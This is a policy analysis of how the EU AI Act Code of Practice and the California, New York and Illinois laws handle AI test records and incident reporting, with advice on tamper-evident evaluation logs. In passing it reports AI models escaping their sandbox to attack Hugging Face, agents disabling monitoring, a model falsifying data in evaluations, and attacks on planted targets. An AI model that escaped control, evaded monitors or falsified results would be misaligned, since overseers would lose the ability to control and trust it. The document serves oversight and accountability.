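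A developer may have no transcripts of tests by outside groups to hand over, because signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of independent evaluators' test runs without express permission. The rule protects evaluators, since a developer that could read their tests might train its next model to pass them. But if a company followed it with Apollo Research, only Apollo might have the transcripts of the runs in which a model falsified data. The Model Report must include the evaluators' reports where these are available and confidentiality allows. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes Article 91 as a power to request information from developers, so the AI Office might need the evaluator's voluntary help to see anything beyond those reports.

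### The ten-year file and the incident file

Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of four things ready for the AI Office: the model's architecture, how the model is integrated into AI systems, the evaluations and their results, and the safety mitigations. They must keep these descriptions for at least ten years after placing the model on the market, which for Astra would mean until at least September 2036.

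Signatories must also keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk assessment and, where they rely on a particular method to comply, their reasons for choosing it. They do not need to hold this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. The ten-year rule appears before this requirement, directly after the four descriptions, and the record of key decisions has no stated retention period, which is a weakness for a regulator who needs the decision memos. A compilation written after a request is also different evidence from a memo written before release, because its writers know which decision the regulator doubts and some of those who made the decision may have left.

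A signatory's annual review of its framework could be more revealing to a regulator. In it, the company must assess whether it has followed the framework and record any instances where it has not, with the reasons. Signatories must send the AI Office the framework and its updates, but the Code does not expressly require them to send the review, so an official would have to know to ask for it.

Measure 9.4 covers serious incidents, such as a major cybersecurity breach or a death in which the model was involved. Signatories must keep the information they gathered for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. If staff wrote a note about a near miss in March 2026 and a related serious incident followed in June 2027, the developer would have to keep the note until at least June 2032. The third draft of the Code set the period at three years, according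 to Freshfields. The information includes the chain of events, the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, and any failure of the safeguards, though the Code requires only a description of the outputs.

The public sees very little of this file. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. They do not need to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

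| Record | Who must have it | Retention period | How the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation under Annex XI | Developers of general-purpose models, apart from exempt open-source ones | None stated for the developer; ten years for a non-EU developer's representative | On request |
| Model documentation under the transparency chapter, with earlier versions | Signatories of that chapter | Ten years after market placement | On request |
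| Model Report, with at least five samples per relevant evaluation | Signatories of the safety chapter | None stated | The signatory sends it |
| Four detailed descriptions | Signatories of the safety chapter | At least ten years after market placement | On request |
| Key decisions and reasons for methods | Signatories of the safety chapter | None stated | The signatory compiles them on request |
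| Serious incident records | Signatories of the safety chapter | At least five years | Incident reports, then on request |
| Complete run logs and checkpoints | Nobody expressly | None | On request, if they still exist |

### Who has signed

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. The others are Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter matters only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk, so most of the 21 have probably taken on little beyond the transparency and copyright chapters.

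The list of signatories grew from 26 companies in August 2025, according to Euronews (2025), to 28 in April 2026, according to the European Commission. By September, eight had left and one had joined, leaving 21. None of the eight is known for a model near the systemic-risk threshold, and all the largest developers that had signed stayed on.

Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed the Code. It refused in 2025, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. TechInformed reported that the first list of signatories had no Chinese companies, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were still missing in September 2026. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it accepted the Model Report, the ten-year descriptions and the incident file, which are the parts most relevant to safety reports. It did not accept the rule on keeping earlier versions of the general documentation, and it has to show by other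 means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright.

Companies that decline to sign the Code lack the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. However, the Code is voluntary, and signing it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. If a signatory discarded its descriptions after four years, the Commission would probably have to show that this breached the Act itself, using the broken commitment as evidence.

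Non-signatories must demonstrate adequate alternative means of compliance, which the Commission assesses. They should use EU SEND, the Commission's secure document platform, to submit a report on how they intend to comply. The records Meta keeps on its models therefore depend on the plan it proposes and how firmly the Commission responds. The Commission could use the Code as its benchmark and insist on ten years of record-keeping and on random samples. It could also accept a shorter period, and the public might not find out.

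### Descriptions or raw records

It makes sense to build the file from descriptions, because any check has to start with one. An official who received the transcripts of the Astra comparison without an explanation would have 108,436 of them, one for each task and model, and would not know what the monitor was looking for. Descriptions also cost less than transcripts, although storage is a small part of the difference. At one megabyte each, all the transcripts would fit on an ordinary laptop. The larger costs are organizing the records so that someone can use them years later, removing personal data, and controlling who can read them.

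Trade secrets are a weaker reason not to keep run logs than they may appear. Logs can reveal how a company prompts, trains and tests its models, but the Act's confidentiality rules cover whatever the authorities obtain under Article 53, including trade secrets. Signatories already tell the AI Office in their Model Reports what techniques they intend to use to develop the model over the next six months. Worries about secrecy also mostly concern handing logs over, and a company could keep them in its own archive without disclosing them.

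Security is a more serious objection. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers may run it without its usual safeguards, and the transcripts may then contain answers the safeguards are meant to block. An archive of such material kept for ten years would attract thieves. A developer could encrypt it and restrict access, as it does with the weights, but could not remove the risk entirely. For the most dangerous tests, keeping only samples and descriptions is defensible. This argument hardly applies to the logs of a coding test.

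However, a developer that describes its own tests will repeat in the file any mistakes it has not noticed. If Anthropic had written its EU file on Claude Opus 4.5 before it corrected its account of the training data, or OpenAI its file on Astra before it found the misconfigured HealthBench runs, the file would presumably have contained the same error. An official comparing the file with the system card would have found no discrepancy.

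Descriptions can still expose a problem when they disagree. For example, the account of test settings in a Model Report might explain why OpenAI gave two figures for how often Sol attacked a planted target. The EU file is also useful for tracing changes of policy. Signatories must include a dated changelog with every framework update, which would have been the natural place to look for the reason Anthropic reworded its threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

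In explaining the Code's rules on serious incidents, Samwald and colleagues, who helped draft it, warn that relevant information may be lost, overwritten or scattered by the time a company learns of an incident, so the company must document it beforehand. Doubts about a safety report also tend to arise after release, but the Code has no equally explicit rule about documenting the test runs behind the report.

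The gap matters most when a developer has left runs out, like the imagined team that wrongly discarded half of its jailbreak attempts. That team's description would give only the number of attempts it counted, and its random samples would come only from those attempts. Unless the team mentioned the discarded attempts, the AI Office would have to ask for the complete list of runs to find them, and the developer would need to have kept that list.

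## What California, New York and Illinois receive or can ask for

California's SB 53 has no equivalent of the Model Report or its random samples (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). A Californian official who doubted a safety report would therefore start with less information than the AI Office has.

### What developers publish

Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. The required items, none of which concern safety testing, are the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

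Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but the law sets no minimum for what a summary contains. According to a California Assembly analysis of a late draft, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. A company could probably satisfy the law by reporting that it tested a model for help with biological weapons, that an outside group repeated part of the work, and that the result fell below its threshold, without giving any numbers that others could check.

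A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to third parties for something other than developing or evaluating it. A model used only inside the company needs no report. This limit matters because of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, when they broke out of their isolated environment, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

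Large developers also have to publish their framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its thresholds, when it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risk from its own use of its models. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An official investigating a reworded threshold, like the one in Anthropic's policy on biological and chemical weapons, would therefore have a dated public explanation to compare with the internal memos. But a company might argue that a change is only a clarification, not a material change, and publish no justification.

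### What goes to OES in confidence

Large developers must send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell OES about in writing. The statute doesn't require OES to approve the schedule.

The word "any" leaves some doubt about what happens if a company makes no assessment. The company's framework has to describe how it assesses risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the company has to comply with that framework. A developer that promised quarterly assessments and made none would therefore be in breach, but one that promised assessments "as appropriate" might have nothing to summarize for a long time.

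Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents. The statute defines four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

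Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to the portal where developers submit the incident reports and the summaries. The public can also report incidents there.

| What the state receives | Who sends it | When | Does the Act require anyone to review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | No |
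| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it | Yes, OES |
| Warning of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | No |
| Report by an employee about danger or a breach of the Act | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | At any time, to the Attorney General among others | No |

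An incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer doesn't have to attach logs, and it may correct the report later but doesn't have to. The chapter gives OES no power to require answers to follow-up questions, so OES could ask for more detail and the developer could decline.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow the definitions are. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake. The models escaped OpenAI's control, but that alone does not bring an attack under the law. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.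 Someone could argue that the attack fell under the fourth kind, since the models got around OpenAI's controls during a test of hacking, not deception. They would then have to show that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI and that there was a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

A later discovery looks closer to the fourth kind. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this by deceiving OpenAI, and this increased the risk enough, OpenAI had to report it to the state within 15 days. Nobody outside the company and the government can find out whether it did.

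OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It requested that the framework "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A wider definition of an incident would bring OES more reports, but each would still be a short statement by the developer.

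### Who can read the confidential filings

The California Public Records Act lets anyone request documents from state agencies, but the legislature exempted incident reports, the summaries on internal use and employees' reports. It reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Journalists and researchers therefore cannot compare what a company told OES with what it wrote in its system card, so only officials can notice a contradiction.

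It is unclear whether the Attorney General can get the summaries on internal use from OES. OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. That provision does not cover the summaries, and OES must restrict access to them to personnel with a specific need to know. An Attorney General investigating a company's claims presumably has such a need, but no provision of the Act expressly allows OES to share the summaries. The Attorney General, who is the only official who can sue under the Act, may therefore have to get them from the company.

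From 1 January 2027, OES must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated report each year on the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due that day. The Attorney General must begin a similar yearly report on what employees have disclosed. Since the law covers only a few companies, OES may have to leave out most details to keep the companies anonymous. A count of incidents would still show whether developers report any.

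### Redacted passages

Developers may redact the documents they publish under the Act to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12(f)* requires them to describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. It doesn't specify when the five years begin.

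If a developer blacks out the names of three dangerous viruses in its account of a biological test, it must keep those names, and an investigator could later check whether they were sensitive enough to justify the redaction. The developer need not keep the model's answers about the viruses, because they were never in the document. It can also avoid the rule altogether by writing a vaguer summary that leaves out the names, because it would then have redacted nothing. The rule therefore preserves more information from companies that write more detailed reports.

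### False and misleading statements

The wording of SB 53's ban on false and misleading statements does not limit it to published documents, so the ban should also cover a misleading summary sent to OES, even though the public never sees that summary.

The exception covers only statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith. A team that never looked at its own grader might have acted in good faith but unreasonably. The Act doesn't specify who has to prove that a statement qualifies, but California law generally puts the burden of proving an exception on the party that relies on it. If a court took that view, a developer that had deleted its test records would struggle to show that its mistaken number had been reasonable. The exception would then give companies a reason to keep records that the Act doesn't require.

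The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed one million dollars, which is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company the Act counts as large. The statute does not specify whether a false figure repeated in a system card, a blog post and a filing to OES is one violation or three. The same penalty applies if a company fails to follow its own framework, so the Attorney General can sometimes bring a case without proving that any statement was false.

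Some statements are harder to prove false than others. Statements about procedure are the easiest to check. If a company claims that a committee approved a model before staff began using it widely, the dates of both events will show whether that is true, and ordinary emails may contain them. A test result is harder to check because the evidence is in run logs and score files, which the company may lawfully have deleted. A statement that risk is "low" is harder still, because even with full records the Attorney General would have to show that nobody could reasonably have believed it.

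In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, which it believed this model could not. Test records could show whether OpenAI was right about the model's autonomy, but not whether it was right about what the framework means. To investigate that, a regulator would want drafts of the framework and any emails in which staff discussed the safeguards before the release.

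### Proving falsity without the logs

Without test records, the Attorney General can still look for contradictions between a company's descriptions of the same test in its system card, its framework and its filings to OES. A company that also sells in Europe has written another description for the AI Office. But the company wrote all of these, so they may contain the same unnoticed mistake.

Other people may hold evidence too, such as an outside evaluator's transcripts or an attack victim's server logs. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies disclosed some breakouts by their agents only after independent researchers had found them. Outside evidence is most useful for checking what a model does on the open internet. Few outsiders would notice a faulty score in a test run entirely inside the company.

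Employees are the remaining source of information, but SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only those who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who built the grading software for a coding test might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, still protects other employees who report violations of the Act.

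SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an internal channel through which covered employees can raise concerns anonymously. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director the employee accuses. If an employee complained in March that a test was faulty and the company published the result in May, the resulting quarterly records could show that its directors knew, which would make it hard for the company to claim good faith. The Act sets no period for keeping these records.

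### The subpoena and the lawsuit against OpenAI

SB 53 contains no power to demand documents, so an investigator has to rely on general law. California's Government Code, from section 11180 onward, lets the head of a state department investigate matters within its jurisdiction, subpoena documents and testimony, and ask a court to enforce the subpoenas. The Attorney General has this power as head of the state's Department of Justice. It covers any relevant records a company has, including logs, drafts and messages, but these sections don't require the company to keep them.

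California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models, but names no statute. OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

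On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The complaint, as quoted in Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack*, also alleges that OpenAI answered his questions with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. Those messages contained high-level descriptions of selected incidents. If this is accurate, OpenAI responded to the state's request for records mostly with further descriptions.

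OpenAI told California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state says this is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Asking a company directly can therefore reveal that it knows more than it has published. But the state can't tell from a total how serious each case was, or whether OpenAI left any out. Bonta's office says the scope of the problem isn't fully known because OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

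No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. It also points to the detailed technical and independent reports published since the attack. Suing should help the state get information, because in a civil case it can ask for documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalize a party that refuses. But a lawsuit is a slow and expensive way to get records that another law might have required the company to hand over at the beginning.

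The claims are for public nuisance and for breaches of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices. Press accounts of the suit mention no claim under SB 53. One likely reason is that the older law is easier to use. To win on fraud, the state generally has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that the company intended to deceive. The older law has no exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and it is not limited to statements about catastrophes. Bonta can therefore challenge what OpenAI told ordinary customers about testing its models safely.

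Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, reports that the state seeks 2,500 dollars per violation, compared with a ceiling of one million dollars in SB 53. The total could still exceed one million dollars, because Californian courts have sometimes counted a violation for each customer a company deceived, and 400 customers would be enough to reach that amount. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he challenges.

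SB 53 bans smaller developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalties don't apply to them. The Attorney General could argue that such statements are punishable under the Unfair Competition Law, which also covers business practices that are unlawful under another statute. SB 53 expressly leaves existing remedies in place. No court appears to have decided this question.

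California also needs staff who can interpret the records it obtains. Its Attorney General planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

### Whether liability rewards silence

One objection to punishing false statements is that it encourages companies to say less. OpenAI published the exact rates at which Sol attacked a planted target and at which Astra falsified data for Apollo Research, and someone could later prove those figures wrong. If a rival wrote only that its model "performed well in tests of unauthorized behavior", that claim would be almost impossible to disprove. If lawyers rather than researchers decided what went into a system card, they might choose the vaguer wording, which is safer for the company but much less useful to everyone else.

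Bonta based his complaint in the California case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and the number that OpenAI gave his office became one of the most widely reported facts about the suit. Another company that read the coverage might volunteer less information.

Defenders of the rule can answer that a large developer can't simply say nothing, because it must publish the summaries. A statement can also mislead through what it omits, so a company that reported good results and left out bad ones could break the ban without printing a false number. The good-faith exception protects a company that corrects an honest mistake, as OpenAI did with Astra's HealthBench scores. Bonta has also attacked OpenAI for being too secretive, arguing in the complaint, as quoted by the Associated Press, that the true extent of its violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

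This answer works against complete silence but less well against vagueness, because the law doesn't say how detailed the summaries must be. The good-faith exception may not reassure a cautious lawyer either, since the company would have to go through an investigation before benefiting from it. A duty to keep test records would address the problem more directly. A company that wrote a vague summary would still have the detailed results on file, so vagueness would protect it much less. California came close to having such a duty in 2024.

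### What the earlier Californian bills would have required

SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained two rules on records that SB 53 lacks. Before using or releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. The developer would then have had to record, "as and when reasonably possible", information on the specific tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. It would have had to keep those records for as long as the model was available plus five years.

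This might not have preserved every run log, since someone can repeat a procedure from a good description of the tasks, prompts, settings and scoring without the original transcripts. But if a repeated test gave a very different result, the Attorney General would have had a strong reason to ask why, and the recorded results would have shown what the company first found. The rule covered only the tests behind the required assessment, so it might not have applied to a comparison of everyday coding behavior like the one in the Astra card.

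Under the second rule, the developer would have had to keep the unredacted report of its yearly outside audit for the same period and give the Attorney General access to it on request. The auditor would have had to describe any cases in which the developer had not complied, so the state could have read a critical account that the developer had not written itself. According to the California Assembly's (2025) analysis of SB 53, the older bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee development.

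In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener, the bill's author, that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he objected to how the bill chose which models to cover. Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which was narrower from the start. An earlier draft sent incident reports to the Attorney General, according to another analysis for the California Assembly, and defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The final version lowered the number of deaths to 50 but sent the reports to OES, so the Attorney General, who can sue, no longer receives them directly.

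Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. The final law dropped the audits that were in an early draft. Those audits would have given companies a reason to keep evidence, and auditors could have reported when it was missing.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act originally had a record-keeping duty much like SB 1047's. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to record the specific tests and results behind their safety assessments in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. They had to keep these records while the model was in use and for five years afterward. Developers also had to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, roughly what California calls a framework, with every revision. The Attorney General and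 the state's homeland security division could ask to see the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. The 2026 amendments replaced much of the original text with provisions modelled on SB 53, and they appear to have dropped the duty to keep test records detailed enough to replicate the tests. The remaining record-keeping rule seems close to California's, which requires a company to keep the passages it redacts. If so, a New York official would have as much difficulty checking a figure in a system card as a Californian one.

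The Act is stricter than SB 53 in other ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline helps preserve evidence, since an official who hears of an incident after three days can ask the company to save logs that it might have deleted by the end of the second week. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill.

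The amendments also created an office for AI oversight in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department is used to examining companies' internal books, and its staff may expect to see the records behind a claim, but its powers over banks do not automatically extend to AI developers. The amended Act mostly covers documents that developers write to comply with it, and the office's rules will probably determine how far the office can request the underlying test results. The Attorney General can use the state's general powers to subpoena evidence of fraud, much as Bonta did in California.

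### Illinois

Illinois SB 315 brings back the outside audit, starting in 2028. An audit can fill part of the gap in the record-keeping rules because it provides an outsider's account of the company's conduct. Its value as evidence will depend on whether the auditors examine run logs and score files or only the company's own documents, and on how long they keep their working papers. An auditor who sees only a summary of a jailbreak test can't discover that the team discarded half of the attempts. The other state laws give developers little reason to save evidence from 2026 and 2027, so the records of older models may no longer exist when the first audits begin.

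### Federal action against the state laws

The federal government could weaken all of these laws. In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, according to CBS News. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. In November 2025 a proposed clause in the annual defense bill would have overridden state laws on AI risks, and 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

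SB 53 also has a provision that could stop incident reports from reaching California even without a conflict with federal law. OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will comply with the federal standard, which counts as compliance with the state's incident rules. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so OES might have to ask the federal government for information that developers now send directly to OES. Some members of Congress have proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to Reuters. Those audits could produce better evidence than SB 53 does if the state could see the results.

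A case about another Californian law, *xAI v. Bonta*, may also affect SB 53. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. The court refused to suspend the law and xAI appealed, according to Simpson. xAI argues, among other things, that forcing it to publish violates its right to free speech. If it won on that ground, SB 53's requirements to publish frameworks and transparency reports would be open to a similar challenge. The Attorney General's power to subpoena records would be much less open to one, because it doesn't require a company to tell the public anything.

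## Keeping evaluation logs and model checkpoints

No law expressly requires a developer to keep complete run logs, so a company that wants its safety report to pass a later check has to decide for itself what to save. By contrast, a US federal rule specifies which records laboratories must keep from animal tests of drugs when a company will use those safety studies to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The rule, 21 CFR Part 58 on good laboratory practice, was first published in 1978.

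The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* covers all "raw data", meaning records that result from a study's original observations and activities and are "necessary for the reconstruction and evaluation of the report". Someone must be able to use these records to trace how a published number was produced and judge whether the study supported its conclusion. Spectroscopy (2016), a trade journal, stresses the word "activities", which means laboratories must record what their staff did as well as what they observed. In AI testing, activities would include jobs that crashed, prompts that testers tried and dropped, and any second grading of a run.

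The FDA's rule generally requires laboratories to keep raw data for two years after the agency approves the product or five years after the company submits the results, whichever is shorter. The Environmental Protection Agency's similar rule, in eCFR's *Records and Reports*, sets a minimum of ten years. Signatories of the EU's Code also keep records for ten years, but these are descriptions of the evidence rather than all of it.

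The FDA can also enforce its rule easily. Its inspectors may copy the raw data, and if a laboratory refuses to let them in, the FDA won't consider the study. FDA guidance also asks companies to include the raw data when they submit full study reports, and companies can hardly refuse because they need approval to sell their drugs. AI developers don't need a regulator's approval to release a model, so a regulator can't put the same pressure on them.

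### What a log has to hold

UK AISI publishes a free testing tool, Inspect, which writes a log for every test it runs. Other organizations use the log format too, including Transluce, a research laboratory whose transcript analysis tool can import Inspect's logs. The table compares what someone would need to reconstruct a result with what Inspect records, according to UK AISI's *Log Files* and *inspect_ai.log*. The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and guides it through a long task. Sampling settings control things such as how random the model's choice of words is.

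| What the log needs | What could go wrong without it | What Inspect records |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint | The weights change while the model's name stays the same | The model's name and settings, but no standard field for a fingerprint of the weights |
| System prompt | Two models get different instructions | The conversation, including any system prompt the tester set |
| Scaffold and tools | A better scaffold raises the score | The version of the test code, the software packages and the tool calls |
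| Sampling settings | A rerun gives different answers for no visible reason | The settings at the start and any changes during the run |
| Every attempt, including failures | The team drops bad runs | The planned and completed numbers of attempts, errors and retries |
| Grader and its version | The grader becomes more lenient between two models | The grader's name and settings, and each score |
| Human ratings | Nobody can tell who overruled the grader | Added or changed scores, with author and date |
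| Timestamps | The order of tests and decisions is unclear | Start and end times for the test and each attempt |

The log's record of which checkpoint was tested is its weakest entry. A developer that tests its own model can add an identifier or fingerprint to the log's free-form notes, but an outside tester who reaches the model over the internet usually can't see the weights. Inspect helps a little by saving the ID of each request sent to several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, except for batched requests. The company could then look up which checkpoint answered, if it has kept its server records.

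Inspect also records whether the test code contained changes missing from the project's version history. If it did, the version number in the log doesn't fully identify the code that ran, and a regulator would need the changed files as well. Inspect stores the conversation itself, but by default it stores the complete raw exchange with the model's server only for the first few calls and for failed calls. A tester who expects a dispute over exact settings should switch on full logging.

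The rule for combining repeated attempts can affect the reported score as much as the attempts themselves. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of completing a dangerous task each time it tries. Its expected average score over five attempts is 20 percent, but the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 67 percent. A developer could truthfully publish either number. Inspect's log records the rule, so a reader can see which one the developer used.

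### How Inspect treats failures and corrections

If a test crashes or someone stops it, Inspect still writes a log. When the tester retries it, Inspect creates a new file with the same task identifier, reuses the completed attempts and leaves the old file in place. Staff can mark attempts as invalid, and Inspect records the time and, if they provide them, the person's name and the reason. The imagined team that wrongly discarded half of its jailbreak attempts would therefore leave traces, unless it deleted the files.

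Inspect handles corrected scores much as the laboratory rule does. Laboratory staff who change an entry must leave the original visible and give the date, the reason and the name of the person responsible. If a tester corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original value and adds the author and time, but giving a reason is optional.

But testers can bypass that function by loading a log, changing it freely and saving it over the old file. UK AISI warns people who open logs from others that "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it". The warning is about software security, but it also applies to regulators. The edit history helps honest staff document corrections but does little to stop dishonest staff from altering logs.

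Logs can also become harder to read as evaluation software changes. UK AISI released version 0.3.285 of Inspect on 25 October 2026 and has since fixed a fault that made some truncated logs look empty. Someone who opened such a log before the fix might have concluded that a test had no results when part of the file was missing. Developers should therefore store a copy of the software with their logs.

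### Making later changes visible

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, or hash, that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always gives a hash of 64 characters. Even a small change to a file gives a completely different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

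A developer can make later edits to its logs detectable by chaining the logs' hashes, so that each hash depends on the one before, and depositing the last with a third party. The third party could be a regulator, a public register or a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time it arrived. Keeping a hash only next to the log achieves little, because anyone who edits the log can calculate a new hash.

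As a simplified example, suppose a team runs three batches of 100 jailbreak attempts, in which 4, 11 and 2 attempts succeed. Starting with a code of 1, the team computes a new code after each batch by multiplying the previous code by 137, adding the number of successes and keeping the last four digits.

| Batch | Successes | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 × 137 + 4 = 141 | 0141 |
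| 2 | 11 | 141 × 137 + 11 = 19,328 | 9328 |
| 3 | 2 | 9328 × 137 + 2 = 1,277,938 | 7938 |

The team deposits 7938 on release day. If someone later changes the 11 to a 1, the second code becomes 9318 and the last becomes 6568. If someone deletes the second batch, the last code becomes 9319. An official who repeats the calculation two years later will see that neither code matches 7938. The toy function has only 10,000 possible codes, so someone who wanted to cheat could find other logs that also give 7938. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible codes and uses the entire file.

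A matching hash doesn't prove that the logs were complete or honest when the team made them. In the same example, if the team had written 1 instead of 11 before calculating the codes, it would have deposited 6568 and every later check would have succeeded. If it had left out the second batch from the beginning, it would have deposited 9319, which would also have matched. A match proves only that the logs existed by the date of the deposit and that nobody has changed them since.

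If a developer deposits a hash only at release, a dishonest employee has the whole testing period, which can last for months, to change a result unnoticed. Depositing a hash every evening would cut that to a few hours.

Leaving runs out is harder to prevent. One remedy is to enter each run in the chain before it starts and add the result when it ends, so that an entry without a result reveals an abandoned run. Similarly, a laboratory's quality assurance unit must keep a master list of all studies with their start dates and current status. Entering runs in advance works only if staff cannot run tests outside the system. The chain could be checked against the computing cluster's own list of jobs.

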